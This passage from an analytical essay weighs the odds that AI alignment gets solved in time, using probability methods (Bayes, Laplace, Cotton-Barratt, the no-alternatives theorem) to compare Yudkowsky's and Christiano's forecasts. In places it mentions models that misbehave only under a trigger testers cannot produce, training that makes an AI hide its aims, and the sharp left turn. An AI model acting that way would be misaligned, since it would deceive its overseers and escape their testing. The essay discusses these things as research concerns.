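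His confidence is harder to reconcile with the posts. In 2008 he would not put a probability on anyone's building a Friendly AI, because the chance depended so heavily on his own choices and on unknown unknowns that any estimate was wildly unstable. To be nearly certain of failure now, he must have learned enough to settle most of those unknowns. MIRI's disappointing results are some support for his confidence, and so is the deadline, since a solution has to come soon to be of any use. But if his certainty comes mainly from searching his mind and finding no path, his own argument from 2008 applies to him. He also wrote then that a person who can state exactly why something is impossible is often close to solving it. He offered no evidence for that rule, but if it is right, a long and precise list of difficulties is a reason for hope.

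### What physics permits

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch holds that people can achieve any physical transformation that the laws of nature don't forbid, once they have the right knowledge. He gives the example of a simple nuclear-fusion reactor. Nobody could build one when he wrote, but physicists were confident that no law ruled it out, so in his view people lacked only the knowledge of how to do it.

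*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on his ideas, concedes that this can sound like the tautology that if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it. But Deutsch also claims that there is no further barrier between what physics allows and what people can learn to do. He does not promise that they will learn it, or say when. His argument about fusion would be equally good whether the first simple reactor were ten years away or five hundred.

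Applied to alignment, the thesis supports a point Yudkowsky already accepts. He expects people to write the textbook from the future if they survive long enough, but his concern is that nobody has it now. In a comment collected in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he grants that the textbook would also let people build an AI they could trust to do alignment research, but says that by then they would not need one.

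Deutsch's optimism also depends on people surviving their mistakes so that they can correct them, which may not happen here. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in stressing that people learn through their mistakes. Deutsch gives researchers good reason to keep making and testing conjectures until the first critical try, but no reason to expect that they will have solved the problem by then.

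### Whether the argument proves too much

The appeal to unknown solutions works for any unsolved problem. Someone could tell a funder with a hundred proposals that, for each one, the possible solutions are unexplored, past inventors could not have described their inventions in advance, and no number of failed attempts proves that a solution does not exist. If the argument supports all hundred equally, it gives her no reason to fund any particular one. It would also have encouraged the Greek geometers to keep looking for a construction that does not exist.

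This objection is fair if the appeal is taken alone. The appeal can block the step from "we have found nothing" to "there is nothing to find", but it cannot show that a solution is likely. To show that, the optimist needs facts that are true of alignment but not of many other open problems. Christiano offers one when he remarks on how little effort society had spent on alignment. The same would be false of factoring large numbers, which he names as a problem that has stayed hard through a very long period of work.

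In the AI Impacts interview he gave other reasons. He thought that adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it on them, was close to working. He admitted that a model might misbehave only under a condition that it can easily detect but testers cannot produce. He hoped to solve this by letting testers describe the condition without producing it, or by reading the model's internal workings, but MIRI's researchers thought neither would be enough. He also said that obstacles MIRI would have defended as hard had turned out, after some thought, to leave approaches to try. Because these claims are specific to alignment, other researchers can examine them and find them wrong, which nobody can do with a bare appeal to the unknown.

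Christiano also drew some hope from his experience with algorithms. He said that if someone generates problems at random, many will be provably impossible. Of the rest, many will yield to a year of effort and many more to ten or a hundred years. This is a reason to expect that alignment has a solution if nobody can prove otherwise, but a weaker reason to expect one in time. If alignment took eighty years to solve, it would still count as soluble in Christiano's argument, but the solution would come too late to prevent the deaths Yudkowsky predicts. Christiano added that the pattern is clearest for cleanly stated problems, and that messier ones are more likely to need a great deal of work.

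### What Christiano concedes

Christiano's 2022 post begins with points of agreement, several of which limit how far his objections reach. He grants that no current plan has a high chance of working without much revision, and that nobody has made sure the problem is a fair one. He also says that people would be much better placed with a plan that at least looked workable on paper. In the comments, he adds that nobody has a plan with an acceptable chance of success that would survive mildly pessimistic assumptions.

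He also grants that people may not be able to settle this dispute as they normally settle technical ones, by seeing what fails. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. And he rejects the attitude that one might as well assume there is hope. Someone who does that plans for a world in which alignment is unusually easy, and even if it is, she will probably have guessed wrong about what makes it easy.

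He told a commenter that most worlds, whether or not they survive, lack the kind of plan Yudkowsky is looking for, and that if alignment is hard, what people end up doing will not closely follow any existing plan. He still thinks the best possible world would have many good plans, and people there would study how each might play out. He would give such a world a very low chance of doom even if alignment were impossible in principle.

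Yudkowsky is, if anything, more confident than Christiano that a solution exists, since he expects the textbook to contain one while Christiano says that nobody guarantees it. They disagree about how likely people are to find and recognise a solution before the first critical try. Yudkowsky thinks he has seen enough to put that chance near zero. Christiano thinks the work done by 2022 left the difficulty mostly unknown, though he adds that the problem may well be very hard and that people may well fail even if it is easy.

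## How far repeated failure should lower the odds of success

Yudkowsky and Christiano estimate very different odds of success from the same failures. We can use probability theory to work out what someone must believe about the attempts before repeated failure justifies giving up, but not to determine whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right.

### What each failure is worth

Suppose a funder gives probability *p* to the claim that a problem has a solution. She also thinks that, if it has one, each attempt finds it with chance *s*, whatever happened in the others. If a solution exists, *n* attempts will all fail with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. If none exists, they are certain to fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives her probability that the problem is solvable after *n* failures:

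*p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ / (*p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*)

If a researcher starts out 50% confident that a problem is solvable, and thinks each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding if it is, twenty failures should lower her confidence to about 26%. It would take about ninety failures in total to lower it to 1%.

The result depends heavily on how good the attempts were. If she had given each attempt a 1% chance of succeeding on a solvable problem, the same twenty failures would leave a 45% chance that the problem is solvable. If she had given each a 20% chance, they would leave about 1%. A funder who knows only that twenty teams have failed therefore knows very little about whether the problem is solvable until she can judge how likely each team was to succeed if it was.

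She also has to ask whether anybody would have noticed a success. If researchers would recognise only half of the correct solutions put in front of them, the 5% becomes 2.5%, and twenty apparent failures leave her estimate at 38%. Yudkowsky believes that the alignment field cannot recognise real progress. If he is right, the field's record is weaker evidence that no solution exists, but its inability to recognise progress is also a bad sign for its future work.

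The formula treats the attempts as independent, and they seldom are. If all twenty shared an approach, she might count them as only two, which would leave her at 47%. She would discount them because the approach itself may be unable to work. Suppose she thinks that, if the problem is solvable, there is a 10% chance that this approach can solve it. However many versions of it fail, she learns at most that the approach doesn't work, which lowers her confidence only to 47%. To get down to 26%, she would have to see people exhaust about ten such approaches, each with a separate 10% chance.

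An outsider can test whether two failures are independent by asking whether the first would have led her to expect the second. Two teams that trained together, share an assumption and get stuck at the same step give her little more evidence than one team would. People in AI alignment have guessed that only ten or twenty researchers have ever proposed an original approach, and that many of these started from similar ideas. If she counts their work as five independent attempts with a 5% chance each, her 50% estimate of success falls only to 44%. To be much more pessimistic, she would need an argument that some common obstacle also blocks the approaches nobody has tried.

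### Failure as evidence of difficulty

In practice the funder does not know *s*, and the failures change her estimate of it too. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the problem has no solution, a 25% chance that it is easy, with each attempt 20% likely to succeed, and a 25% chance that it is hard, with each attempt 1% likely to succeed. Before anyone has tried, she gives the first attempt about a 5% chance of success.

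After twenty failures, her probability that a solution exists has dropped from 50% to 29%. Her probability that the next attempt will succeed has dropped proportionally much more, from 5% to less than 0.4%. The failures have almost ruled out the easy version of the problem, but the hard version would probably have produced twenty failures anyway. So she can still think it quite possible that a solution exists while expecting very little from the next attempt.

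Yudkowsky is an extreme case of this. His *p* is close to 1, so the formula still gives a figure close to 1 after any ordinary number of failures. The failures can only have raised his estimate of how much work alignment needs. To assess his forecast, we need a way to reason about problems of unknown difficulty.

### When nobody knows how much work is needed

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple method for problems where nobody knows how much work is needed, even to within a factor of ten. His examples are building an economical fusion reactor, proving or disproving a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and writing a concrete description of human values. He contrasts these with giving every child a laptop, which is hard but has a cost that people can estimate.

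He simplifies by assuming that each problem has a threshold amount of work. People solve the problem completely when they reach it and have nothing until then. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the threshold can spread her belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the threshold is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 person-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. (A person-year is one person's work for a year.) After people have spent an amount of effort *E* without success, she rules out everything below *E* and spreads her belief over the range from *E* to *b*, the largest amount she thinks the problem could need.

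The chance that they succeed by the time they have multiplied total effort by *k* is the share of the remaining scale that they cover:

ln *k* / ln(*b*/*E*)

If *b* is a thousand times *E*, three tenfold steps remain, and the next one (*k* = 10) has a 33% chance of containing the solution. Each doubling of effort has about a 10% chance. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses the same baseline. It argues that few problems that can be solved in theory are ten times less tractable than this, since they would need a thousandfold increase in effort for the same 10% chance.

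*b* is a guess, but the logarithm limits the effect of a bad one. If the funder makes *b* another thousand times larger, the 33% drops only to 17%. The amount of work each step takes matters more. After 1,000 person-years of failure, the next tenfold step takes 9,000 more, and the one after that takes another 90,000.

Under this method, failure oddly raises the estimated chance of success. If people fail throughout the next tenfold step, the chance of succeeding in the step after it rises to 50%, and if they fail again it rises to 100%. This is because the funder was sure from the start that *b* would be enough. In a follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt multiplies the result by the probability that people will succeed by the time they have spent *b*. That probability is very small for something like a perpetual motion machine.

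That probability has to fall as failures accumulate. For example, the funder might begin with a 50% chance that the problem needs between one and a million person-years, and a 50% chance that it has no solution. A thousand person-years of failure cover three of the six tenfold steps in that range. Her probability that the problem is solvable falls to one in three, and her chance of success in the next tenfold step is a third of that, or 11%.

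### Laplace's rule and the 90% answer

A much older method gives far better odds. In the early nineteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the next trial is to succeed if we know nothing about the process except its record. He treated every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After *n* trials with *S* successes, his rule of succession puts the next trial's chance of success at (*S* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After twenty failures and no successes, that is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. If people then make another 180 attempts, which makes the total ten times as large, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 90%.

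Laplace's rule requires a count of trials, but time and effort have no natural unit to count as one trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate this with two imaginary seismologists who have both watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and estimates a one in three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Her colleague treats it as ten yearly trials and estimates a ten in twenty-one chance for the same period. Their estimates differ only because they chose different units.

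Sevilla and Erdil solve this by letting the unit shrink towards zero. After a period *T* without a success, the chance of none during a further period *t* is then 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). If the total period, *T* + *t*, is *k* times *T*, the chance of a success during *t* is 1 − 1/*k*. This chance is 50% when the total is twice *T* and 90% when it is ten times *T*.

So for *k* = 10, one method gives 33% and the other 90% from the same record of failure, because they start from different assumptions. Sevilla and Erdil would have preferred to assume complete ignorance about the rate of success, giving equal weight to every order of magnitude. With no successes on record, that leads to the absurd conclusion that no success will ever come. They avoid it by adding one imaginary "virtual success" to the record, which makes very low rates unlikely and accounts for much of the 90%.

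They warn that the rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait, and that it is unsuitable when the period observed is much shorter than the period forecast. At *k* = 10, the forecast covers nine times the period observed. They also point out that every rule of this family assumes a success will come eventually.

Cotton-Barratt's method also needs an added assumption, in its case an upper limit *b* on the scale of effort. Without that limit, a uniform distribution over an endless logarithmic scale gives any finite increase in effort zero chance of success. Complete ignorance of a problem's difficulty yields no usable forecast, so both methods depend on an assumption about it.

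Laplace's rule starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that very low rates are more common than this assumes, because many processes succeed only in rare cases. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* adds that "always succeeds" and "never succeeds" may deserve extra weight before any attempts are observed.

If the funder starts with a 50% chance that the problem is unsolvable and spreads the rest evenly over all success rates, twenty failures lower her probability that it is solvable to about 5%. If she instead assumes that a solvable problem has a fixed 5% chance of being solved on each attempt, the same failures lower it only to 26%. The even spread has a larger effect because it implies an average success rate of one in two for solvable problems. She therefore expects such problems to be solved quickly, and a run of failures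 suggests that this one is unsolvable. Laplace's rule looks hopeful only if she excludes the possibility that the problem is unsolvable.

### The Lindy effect

The time-invariant rule also implies that a problem open for thirty years has an even chance of staying open for thirty more. Statisticians call this pattern the Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. The philosopher Ord (2023) works out when the effect holds in *The Lindy Effect*, and his analysis exactly explains the gap between 33% and 90%.

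The astrophysicist Richard Gott began, like Cotton-Barratt, by giving equal weight to every order of magnitude of a thing's total lifespan. He then divided the weight on each lifespan by its length, because a thing that lasts longer can be found at more ages, which makes finding it at any particular age less likely. Applied to the effort a problem needs, Gott's reasoning gives 1 − 1/*k*. Leaving out the division and adding an upper limit gives Cotton-Barratt's formula.

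Gott's adjustment makes sense for somebody who turns up at a random moment. Ord recounts that Gott, visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell twenty years later. A researcher who has followed a problem from the beginning has no reason to make the same adjustment. If the problem needs more effort than it has received, she was bound to reach the present level without a solution, whether it needs twice as much or a thousand times as much. The failures so far therefore give her no reason to think the smaller figure more likely. This is a reason for people inside the field to prefer the logarithmic method, provided that they can defend their upper limit.

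Ord also points out that the Lindy effect does not mean a problem gets harder the longer it stays open. Suppose a problem has a constant yearly chance of being solved, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year without a solution is evidence against the higher possible values, so the forecast wait for a solution gets longer even though the problem has not changed.

The predicted wait for a solution can lengthen even while the problem gets easier. If the yearly chance of a solution grows in proportion to the problem's age, but at an unknown rate, a problem open for thirty years has an even chance of being solved within about twelve more. For a problem open for sixty years, the wait is about twenty-five. This effect disappears only if the yearly chance grows exponentially or faster. A field whose workforce grows by a fixed percentage each year is close to that case, and Cotton-Barratt's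 method gives such a field the same chance of success every year until it reaches the upper limit.

### Davidson's forecast for AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, used the record of past failure to forecast when AGI might arrive. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much work people had done and that nobody had yet built AGI. He then asked what chance she should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

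Laplace's rule, with each year as a trial, gives 20%. Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. He instead guessed the first-year chance from comparable cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build, and favoured a figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the first-year chance is 1 in *X*, the simplest version of his method gives a 1 in (*X* + *n*) chance of success in the next year after *n* years of failure. Laplace's rule sets *X* at 2.

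With *X* at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. The chance of AGI within sixteen years of 1956, before anyone had failed, would have been about 5%. More than six decades of failure therefore make little difference to someone who expected the work to take centuries. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against AGI arriving by 2036, and that anyone who gave it a very low chance must have started with a low expectation or had other evidence.

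The unit used to measure effort mattered more. Davidson's central figure rose from 4% to 8% when he counted researcher-years instead of calendar years, and to 15% when he counted computing power, because both were growing fast. He combined these versions, gave an initial 10% chance to AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

He had deliberately left out all evidence of how close AI systems were to the goal. Christiano used that evidence in his far higher estimate for superintelligence. A forecast from the failure record alone is a starting point that direct evidence about progress can quickly outweigh. The same is true for alignment, where such evidence could raise or lower the forecast.

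### The effort spent on alignment so far

In 2025 about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, based on the staff of 68 active organisations. That number had grown by about 21% a year since 2010. Roughly 500 more people worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These counts are rough because they leave out many people at universities and companies who work on safety without the label, and include some staff who mostly do other things. The figure of 620 also covers all of technical safety, of which alignment is only a part.

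If effort has grown at a constant rate *f*, Cotton-Barratt's formula gives the total so far as the current yearly figure divided by 1 − 1/(1 + *f*). With 620 people and 21% growth, the total is about 3,600 person-years. MIRI's research, with roughly a dozen people for a decade, accounts for about 120 of them. At 21% growth the total doubles every 3.6 years, so when Yudkowsky made his announcement in April 2022, people had done only about half of the work they had done by the end of 2025.

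The table applies the methods to this record, assuming that a solution exists and that growth continues at 21%. The logarithmic column sets the upper limit at a thousand times past effort, or what 100,000 people would do in 36 years. The columns based on calendar years start in 2000, when MIRI was founded, and the last one uses the top of the range that Davidson favoured for AGI.

| Time left from the end of 2025 | Cotton-Barratt, person-years | Sevilla and Erdil, person-years | Sevilla and Erdil, calendar years | Davidson, 1% chance in the first year |
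|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| 5 years | 14% | 61% | 17% | 4% |
| 10 years | 28% | 85% | 29% | 7% |

These figures halve for someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance that a solution is within reach. The answers for ten years range from 7% to 85%, although every column assumes the same lack of success. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano can get his forecast from the number of failures alone, because it depends mostly on how hard he thought such problems were before he counted the failures.

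With a year or so left, three of the four methods give a less than 5% chance of success, so a person who expects superintelligence that soon can be very pessimistic without believing that alignment is unusually hard. Someone who expects it in ten years would need evidence about alignment itself to be almost certain of failure. Records of how long mathematical conjectures stayed open could help narrow the range of estimates for problems in general, but we still wouldn't know how closely alignment resembles a conjecture.

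### Where the calculation breaks down

All these methods count every person-year equally. Yudkowsky and Soares think that most safety research avoids the central difficulties, but even if they are right, the forecast may not be much worse. If only a tenth of past work and a tenth of future work is relevant, relevant effort still grows by the same factor, so Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives the same answer as before. By Cotton-Barratt's method, with the same upper limit in person-years, the ten-year figure falls from 28% to 21%.

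The forecast changes much more if future work is better or worse than past work. Yudkowsky's claim that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise is about the quality of future work. If he is right, the field can hire thousands of people while relevant effort hardly grows, and any method that counts effort should give a chance of success close to zero. A funder who wants to test his claim should look at what recent recruits have found, not how many there are.

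The methods also give some chance of success at any moment, even tomorrow, and people can often see enough to rule that out. Cotton-Barratt notes that we can be nearly sure an extra $100 will not solve fusion today, however little we know about the total cost. He says travel to other stars is certainly far off, and that the logarithmic method would be badly wrong about it. Yudkowsky's observation that nobody has a workable plan is evidence that success in alignment can also be ruled out, at least for the next year or two. That evidence is stronger if researchers usually have a plan shortly before they succeed.

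The logarithmic method is hard to apply to a deadline because it measures effort, while a deadline is set in years. Ten times as many researchers may not do in one year what the original group would have done in ten. Some results have to come before others, and newcomers need guidance from the few people who could otherwise be doing the research. If such delays dominate, the calendar columns are the better guide, and using them lowers Sevilla and Erdil's ten-year figure from 85% to 29%.

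The calculation also gives only the chance of finding a solution. Cotton-Barratt rules out difficulties below *E* provided that people would have recognised a success. With alignment, they may be unable to confirm a success until the first critical try. If there were a 28% chance that somebody finds a sound method within ten years, and a 50% chance that developers would then identify it among its rivals and use it, the chance of a good outcome by this route would be 14%.

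New tools can make past failures nearly irrelevant. Davidson allows for this by changing the date from which he counts failures, and in some versions he starts in 2000 instead of 1956. If we think useful experiments on alignment became possible only in 2020, Sevilla and Erdil's calendar rule gives a 50% chance of success in the five years after 2025, compared with 17% if we count from 2000. Choosing the date requires judging which past failures resemble future attempts.

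The largest change of this kind would come if AI systems did much of the research, as Christiano hopes. If they brought the total to a hundred times what people had done by the end of 2025, Cotton-Barratt's method would give a 67% chance of a solution and Sevilla and Erdil's rule would give 99%. Those figures assume that AI systems' work is as varied and sound as people's. A million copies of one system share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so their attempts may be worth no more than a few independent ones. The same systems can also help build more capable AI sooner, which would leave less time to use whatever they find.

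## What weight to give solutions nobody has thought of

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that no existing plan for alignment is likely to work as it stands. Most of the remaining hope therefore lies in solutions nobody has proposed yet, including changes to existing plans. To forecast success, each has to decide how much weight to give these solutions without being able to describe them.

### The catch-all hypothesis

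A person using Bayes' rule divides their confidence among competing hypotheses, in shares that have to add up to 100%. This makes sense only if one of the listed hypotheses is true. The statistician G. A. Barnard objected that it is "just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses", in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted online as *G.A. Barnard* (2015). The usual remedy is to add what philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, that all the others are false.

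*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) describes a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it does not. All five tests come back positive. If she was undecided between the two at first, she should now think the careless kitchen 3.2 million times as likely as the careful one. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive whatever was in the food. If she had given this possibility a probability of 1% at the start, it would now be about 98%.

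The inspector could have reserved that 1% for the catch-all before she thought of the test strips, but she would not have known how to update it. She would have needed to know how likely five positive tests were if neither of her explanations was right, and that depends on what the right explanation is.

As Wenmackers and Romeijn recount, the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 leaving the catch-all without a probability. The philosopher John Earman later considered treating it as a reserve from which each new theory takes its starting probability. He was dissatisfied with this, partly because later theories would have to start with less and less. Wenmackers and Romeijn also take new hypotheses out of the catch-all, but they leave its probability undetermined and keep the ratios between the old hypotheses fixed. So after the inspector thinks of the test strips, the careless kitchen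 is still 3.2 million times as likely as the careful one.

A funder can reason about alignment in the same way. She may conclude that one proposal is three times as likely to work as another without judging proposals nobody has made. But she cannot calculate from such comparisons the chance that somebody will solve the problem. Any forecast of that chance, including Yudkowsky's and Christiano's, includes a value for the catch-all, and the rules of probability don't determine that value.

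In *Vindication*, a reply to a critic, Shimony does argue that a seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a probability high enough that it could be accepted after an investigation. He would favour serious proposals over frivolous ones and over those that nobody has suggested. By this rule, Yudkowsky should seriously consider a worked-out plan from a competent researcher, even though he expects to find a flaw in it. The rule doesn't require him to give the same consideration to a general confidence that something will turn up.

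### Theories that scientists failed to think of

History gives some reason to expect that there are solutions nobody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006) that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to the theories they held. Physicists, for example, moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's and on to today's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, which sets out his argument, the evidence available at each stage also supported the later theories, but nobody had thought of them yet. Stanford infers that scientists today are probably missing alternatives too.

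One of his cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, pangenesis. Darwin supposed that every cell of the body sheds tiny particles, or gemmules, which multiply, collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring, where they direct its growth. The theory explained why children resemble their parents and why some traits reappear after several generations. Darwin did not see that parent and child might instead resemble each other because both develop from the same hereditary material, which is roughly how modern genetics explains it. He failed to grasp this even when Francis Galton presented him with such a theory.

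Darwin's failure shows that a very able person can study a question for years without noticing the right kind of answer. It gives less reason to hope for an answer soon, because he published pangenesis in 1868 and the work that established modern genetics began after 1900. Stanford's cases also come from fields in which somebody eventually found the alternative, so we cannot learn from them how often a search finds nothing.

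Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, accept that Darwin overlooked the alternative but point out that other biologists did not share his confidence in pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes praised the theory for grouping many facts together but did not consider it established, because every part of it was an inference. The botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns in it, beginning with the existence of the gemmules. Both wanted evidence, beyond the theory's ability to explain heredity, that the gemmules existed and could do what Darwin said. Scientists who insist on such evidence are less likely to be misled when they have overlooked an alternative.

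The same test applies to the pessimist's explanations of failure. Soares attributes the weakness of many plans to the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities outrun its alignment. Human evolution suggests that such a turn can happen, but we can still only infer that one will happen in AI systems. A sharp left turn would explain why so many plans fail, but this adds little to the evidence that one will happen.

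Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, grants that scientists have always missed alternatives but denies that this discredits everything they believe. Physicists have held very different theories of the electron, but they all believed in negative charge, and experimenters could systematically manipulate things that had it. He expects such knowledge to survive when a theory is abandoned. If he is right, an experimental finding that a training method makes an AI hide its aims would probably outlast today's theories of alignment. The broader claim that every training method will have such a fault would be much less secure.

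*Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (Magnus 2009) replies to Chakravartty by defending Stanford's argument on the grounds that it explains why science falls short when it does. The explanation is the limits of human theorists, which affect optimists and pessimists alike. If alignment researchers cannot think of every solution, they probably cannot think of every danger either.

### When a fruitless search is evidence

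From the 1980s, particle physicists strongly believed in the Higgs mechanism, part of the standard account of how particles get their mass, because nobody had found an alternative that fitted the data. They were right. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* that such reasoning can be sound.

They consider a scientific theory, H, and write T for the claim that it agrees with all past and future observations. F is the fact that scientists have searched hard for an alternative to H and not found one. *Y* is the number of suitable alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone knows them. *D* is the difficulty of finding one, which also reflects how clever the scientists are and what resources they have. The theorem is that F makes T more probable:

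P(T | F) > P(T)

It holds under five conditions:

- Once we know *Y*, learning F gives us no further information about T.
- *Y* and *D* are independent of each other.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that the search fails, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes T more likely.
- At least two values of *Y* are possible for which the smaller value makes T strictly more likely and also, at some possible level of difficulty, makes the search strictly more likely to fail.

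The proof compares these possible values in pairs. Let *yᵢ* be the probability that there are *i* alternatives, *dⱼ* the probability that the difficulty is *j*, *tᵢ* the probability of T if there are *i* alternatives, and *fᵢⱼ* the probability that the search fails if there are *i* alternatives and the difficulty is *j*. Then

P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ *dⱼ yᵢ yₖ* (*tᵢ* − *tₖ*)(*fᵢⱼ* − *fₖⱼ*)

where the sum runs over all values of *i*, *j* and *k*. If *i* is smaller than *k*, neither difference in brackets can be negative, and if *i* is larger, neither can be positive. Their product is therefore never negative, and the last condition makes at least one product positive. The theorem even allows for infinitely many alternatives, provided that the scientist is not certain of it.

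To apply the theorem to alignment, let T be the claim that no workable plan exists and *Y* the number of workable plans. T is then true exactly when *Y* is zero, which satisfies the theorem's conditions on how T and *Y* are related. If the search had any chance of finding a plan, its failure is evidence that none exists. Christiano cannot reasonably deny this, but he can question how strong the evidence is.

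Dawid and colleagues warn that failure to find a solution also supports the claim that the problem is too hard for current science, and may support it more than the claim that no solution exists. Suppose the funder gives a 10% chance that no workable plan for alignment exists and a 50% chance that alignment is too hard for the present field. If a plan exists, she expects the search to fail 95% of the time when the problem is too hard for the field and 20% of the time otherwise. After a failed search, the probability that no plan exists rises from 10% to only 16%, while the probability that the problem is too hard for the field rises from 50% to 77%.

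The 77% supports Yudkowsky's view more than the 16% does, since he already believes that a solution exists. But it applies to the field that searched for one. If AI systems later do most of the research, as Christiano hopes, the funder will have to estimate the difficulty again for researchers with different abilities.

The theorem requires *Y* and *D* to be independent, but a problem with few solutions is usually harder to solve. Dawid and colleagues therefore define *D* to cover only sources of difficulty unrelated to the number of alternatives. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proves a more general version of the theorem to deal with the independence assumption. A funder who applies the theorem to alignment still has to avoid counting the same difficulty in both *Y* and *D*.

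The strength of the argument also depends on what counts as one plan. The physicists were confident of the Higgs mechanism in general, but not of any particular version. If every variation of a training method counts as a separate plan, alignment researchers have examined only a tiny share of the possible plans. If a plan is a general approach, they may have examined a good share, but then the funder needs a reason to think that the whole approach will fail because a few versions did.

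### How many alternatives to expect

The theorem does not specify how probable each number of alternatives is before the search begins. The philosopher Tushar Menon objected that the no alternatives argument carries significant weight only if someone chooses implausible starting probabilities. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the probabilities the argument needs are plausible in a successful field of research.

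Dawid and his co-authors suggest estimating how many alternatives a theory has from its research programme's record of predictions. If many alternatives fitted the evidence equally well, scientists would seldom choose the one that goes on to predict new observations correctly. If they have repeatedly chosen theories that did, those theories probably had few alternatives, and a similar new theory probably has few as well. They admit that philosophy has no such record of tests, so the method can't measure the argument's strength there. Alignment has the same problem, since nobody has tried a plan on a superintelligence.

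A funder can at least estimate how often the field still produces new approaches. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a new kind as roughly the share of items so far that are the only ones of their kind. If she sorts 50 past attempts by approach and finds that ten used an approach no other attempt did, the next attempt has about a 20% chance of using a new one. If people have tried every approach several times, the chance is close to zero.

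The estimate assumes that future attempts will be made by similar people using similar methods to those of the past. It also does not show whether a new approach would work. But members of a field have more reason to expect a solution nobody has thought of if the field keeps producing new approaches than if it keeps returning to the same few.

### Unlisted ways of failing

A forecast has to include both the solutions nobody has thought of, which Christiano emphasises, and the problems nobody has foreseen, which Yudkowsky emphasises. Suppose the funder gives a 10% chance that one of the existing plans can overcome every known objection, and a 30% chance, independent of the first, that somebody will find a new plan that can. The chance of having at least one such plan in time is then 37%. If such a plan has a 50% chance of failing for a reason nobody has listed, the chance of success falls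 to about 19%.

She would have arrived at 37% if she had counted only the unlisted solutions, and at 5% if she had counted only the unlisted ways of failing. A person who considers only one of these can therefore reach a hopeful or a gloomy figure from the same starting point.

Engineers can usually repair an unlisted fault after it appears, but not on a first critical try. How much the funder should deduct for such faults therefore depends largely on how many of them will appear in weaker systems beforehand. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how many will.

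Yudkowsky argues, using the example of a rocket, that a surprise will more often ruin a plan than rescue it. This applies once people rely on a plan. It is not a reason to give less weight to solutions nobody has thought of, because finding one would give people another plan to choose from.

### The missing branches of a fault tree

An experimenter who knows what is missing from a list can test how well people judge what it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, ran such a test with reasons why a car might not start. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They asked people to imagine a set of cases in which a car would not start and to divide them among the branches.

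People who saw the full tree put about 8% of the cases under "all other problems" and about 39% under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 47% under "all other problems". They put only 14% there and assigned most of the cases from the missing branches to the branches they could still see.

Experienced mechanics made the same kind of error. The experimenters showed one group of mechanics the full tree and another a tree with three branches missing. They asked both groups to imagine 100 cars that would not start. The mechanics with the shorter tree raised the share they assigned to "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

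Part of the shortfall may come from how people read the labels. A mechanic who sees no ignition branch may reasonably count some ignition faults as battery faults or other engine problems. This is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, since vandalism, for example, doesn't obviously belong under any of the mechanical branches.

This error affects people on both sides of the alignment dispute. Someone who finds a flaw in every proposed solution on a list will tend to be too pessimistic, because she gives too little weight to solutions that aren't on it. A developer can become too confident in the same way, by answering every danger on a list and giving too little weight to the ones it leaves out. If they are like the mechanics, expert knowledge won't fully protect either of them.

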